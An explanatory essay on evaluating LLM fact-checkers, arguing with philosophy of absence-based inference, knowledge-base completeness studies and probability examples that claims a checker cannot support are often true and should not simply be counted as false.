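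In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, annotators found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough information to decide. Empty searches explain almost none of the 559, since only two claims in the whole collection had no page to read, and the average claim had more than nine. A checker that can only label claims "supported" or "unsupported" would call both the 250 refuted claims and the 559 undecided ones unsupported. At least 31% of these 809 claims are false. If the undecided claims are false as often as the decided ones, 46% of the 809 are false, but nobody has tested that assumption.

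Rechecking rejected claims helps show how many are actually false. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news reporting by AI systems, describes a review of more than 200 claims that an automatic judge had flagged as false but experts had marked as true. In 60% of these cases, the flag was correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including the flags that the experts had accepted from the start, about 85% of all flags were correct or defensible. The share of flagged claims that were false was probably lower, because "defensible" is a looser standard than "false".

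### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often infer that a claim is false because they haven't heard it reported. Someone who follows the news would know if a former American president had died last week, so if they have heard nothing, they have a good reason to think he is alive. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg named a chapter after this argument, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

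*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for reliably inferring that a claim is false from a lack of support for it. An automatic checker can fail to meet each one.

| Condition | What it requires | How a checker can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Some source covers the subject | The encyclopedia has no article on the person |
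| Reliable coverage | The source would report the fact if it were true | The article leaves out minor facts |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to report it | The snapshot is older than the event |
| Silence | The source has not reported it | The fact is on another page, as with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper |
| Receptivity | The reader would have noticed a report | The retriever misses the passage or the judge misreads it |

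The main requirement, as Pedersen and Kallestrup express it, is that for a high proportion of claims, someone relying on the source has evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. In the formula, this means that c is close to 1 and f is close to 0. They argue that when this requirement is met, lacking good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it.

The proportion can be high overall but low for a particular kind of claim. An encyclopedia may record nearly all of an actor's leading roles but hardly any of his hobbies. The relevant value of c is therefore the one for claims like the one in question.

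In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, as the odds calculation above does. Suppose a search for a fossil intermediate between two species has a 1% chance of success if they share an ancestor and no chance if they don't. Finding one would prove that they share an ancestor. Finding none would be very weak evidence that they don't, raising the odds against a shared ancestor by a factor of only 1/0.99, because the search would probably have failed either way.

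A checker with a poor source has the same asymmetry. With c = 0.4 and f = 0.03, a "supported" verdict multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 13, while an "unsupported" verdict multiplies the odds that it is false by 1.6.

### A missing film and a missing donation

Min and colleagues' category of "page-level contradiction" relies on Goldberg's kind of argument. In one of their examples, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but her page does not mention the film, and the film's page does not mention her.

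Min and colleagues also put in this category the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities over the years. His page does not mention any donations. But while actors' pages normally list notable films, they don't necessarily mention donations.

Suppose Wikipedia would record 90% of true claims like the one about Faye and 10% of true claims like the one about Kang, with p and f as before. Finding no support in Wikipedia then raises the probability that the claim is false from 20% to 71% for Faye, but only to 21% for Kang. "Contradiction" is a strong but defensible label for the claim about Faye, while "insufficient evidence" is the right one for the claim about Kang.

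The argument about the film is also limited, because Faye might have had a small part that neither page lists. But PerplexityAI called the film notable, which makes its absence from the pages stronger evidence against the claim. The second page adds less evidence than it seems to, because an editor who knew about the part might have updated both pages, and one who didn't would have updated neither.

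An automatic judge given five passages is at a disadvantage to the annotators, who could read the whole page. Min and colleagues note that establishing that an actor did not appear in a film often requires reading the whole page.

What a page should mention depends on its purpose, not on what a reader asks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* gives little sign that sources are more likely to cover the claims that matter most to a reader. Excluding claims that were impossible to evaluate, annotators lacked enough information for 30% of those that directly answered the user's question and 30% of those that added related details. The share was higher, at 54%, only for claims with no direct relation to the question.

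### Open and closed worlds

Database researchers face the same problem with knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which store facts as a subject, a relation and a value. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) compares several assumptions about missing facts. Its sample entry for Marie Curie lists one citizenship, Polish, and no pets.

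| Assumption | "Curie was an Australian citizen" | "Curie was a French citizen" | "Curie had a pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world: whatever is missing is false | False | False | False |
| Open world: whatever is missing is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Partial completeness: if one value is present, all of them are | False | False | Unknown |

Curie did hold French citizenship, so the closed-world and partial-completeness assumptions both give a wrong answer in the middle column. The open-world assumption avoids this mistake, but it also can't reject the Australian claim.

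The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of employees or a university's register of students, which includes everyone in the group and no one else. Treating every claim that an encyclopedia doesn't support as false applies the same assumption to the encyclopedia. The rule for refuted claims in *LLMPEDIA* follows the open-world assumption instead.

Even ordinary contradictions depend on some assumption of completeness. A judge can reject a claim that gives the wrong opening year for a school only because a school has just one opening year. The same reasoning fails for relations that can have several values. For example, a page that names one of an actor's films does not contradict a claim that the actor appeared in another.

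A name's absence from a list can be evidence that a claim is false if the source states that the list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues show such a statement for a film's cast list on the database IMDb. A count can also show that a list is complete. If a reliable page reports that Curie supervised eight students and names all eight, and Louis de Broglie is not among them, she did not supervise him. A checker could treat a missing name as a refutation in these cases and as insufficient evidence elsewhere.

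For some relations, nobody could say what a complete list would contain. Albert Einstein's hobbies included playing the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether walking or eating chocolate should also count. It is similarly unclear how small a charity donation a biography should record.

### How coverage varies with topic and fame

In *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues measured how often the 2015 versions of two knowledge bases, YAGO and Wikidata, had nothing missing for a given subject and relation. For relations with exactly one value, such as place of birth, they could count the gaps automatically. For others, such as children, crowd workers looked for missing values in the first four results of a web search. They defined "popular" subjects as the 5% with the most facts in the knowledge base.

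| Relation | YAGO, all subjects | YAGO, popular | Wikidata, all subjects | Wikidata, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 16% | 73% | 36% | 90% |
| Place of death | 43% | 97% | 81% | 97% |
| Director of a film | 25% | 91% | 68% | 95% |
| Places of education | 80% | 89% | 82% | 57% |
| Children | 55% | 78% | 54% | 25% |
| Spouses | 38% | 66% | 40% | 29% |

These percentages show how often a missing value means that there is nothing to add, and this varies greatly by relation. They are not values of c, because a childless person with no children listed counts as complete.

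A person's fame is an unreliable guide to whether Wikidata's information about them is complete. Popular people were much more likely to have a birthplace listed, but the lists of their children and spouses were more often incomplete. One likely reason is that the workers could find a famous person's unlisted children on the web, but not an obscure person's. The samples of 200 subjects per relation also contained few popular people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

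The results also count against using partial completeness for every kind of fact. When Wikidata listed at least one citizenship for a person, the list was complete 95% of the time, but when it listed at least one child, the list was complete only 15% of the time. Galárraga and colleagues did not test actors' films, but since most actors make several, one listed film is little reason to think the list is complete.

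A method ecologists use to count the fish in a pond can give a rough value of c for a text checker. They mark, say, 7 fish, release them and make a second catch. If 40% of that catch has marks, the 7 were probably about 40% of all the fish, so the pond holds about 17. For a text checker, the claims that Wikipedia supports are the marked fish, and the claims that web search supports are the second catch. In Amatya and colleagues' biographies, the subject's Wikipedia article supported about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, which suggests a c of about 0.4. The true value may well be lower, because well-known facts tend to appear in both sources and the web results can include Wikipedia itself.

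Scores for famous and obscure subjects can't replace such an estimate, because p may change along with c. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three language models on subjects in three bands of popularity. From the least to the most popular band, precision rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2, fell from 69% to 62% for GPT-5.4 and changed little for Llama 4 Scout. If better coverage of popular subjects were the main influence on precision, it should have risen for all three models.

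### Distrust without disbelief

The opposing view is that a reader is right to distrust a claim that nobody can source, whatever the value of c. Philosophers ask a similar question about whether a hearer should believe a speaker who offers only his word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the "Vulnerability Problem" and isolates it by considering a single sentence from a single speaker, with no corroboration. An unsupported atomic claim is much like that sentence. The entry also assumes a setting where people are expected to be truthful, which a reader can't take for granted with a language model.

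The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists arguments for demanding more than a speaker's word, including that speakers can deceive and that believing too easily is irresponsible. Deception may be irrelevant when a model has made a mistake in a biography, but the worry about believing too easily applies to any fluent text. Min and colleagues' principle of checking claims against a source that users trust fits well with the view that a speaker's word is not enough.

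These arguments are about whether to rely on a claim, not whether it is false. With c = 0.4 in the example above, an unsupported claim has a 71% chance of being true, so calling it false would usually be wrong. A hospital could still be right to leave it out of a leaflet. If printing a false claim does nine times as much harm as omitting a true one, the hospital should print only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true. Only the supported claims in the example, at 98%, meet that threshold.

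The hospital can follow this rule without deciding that any omitted claim is false. But a researcher who wants to report how many false claims a model makes needs either an estimate of c or a second check of the claims that failed.
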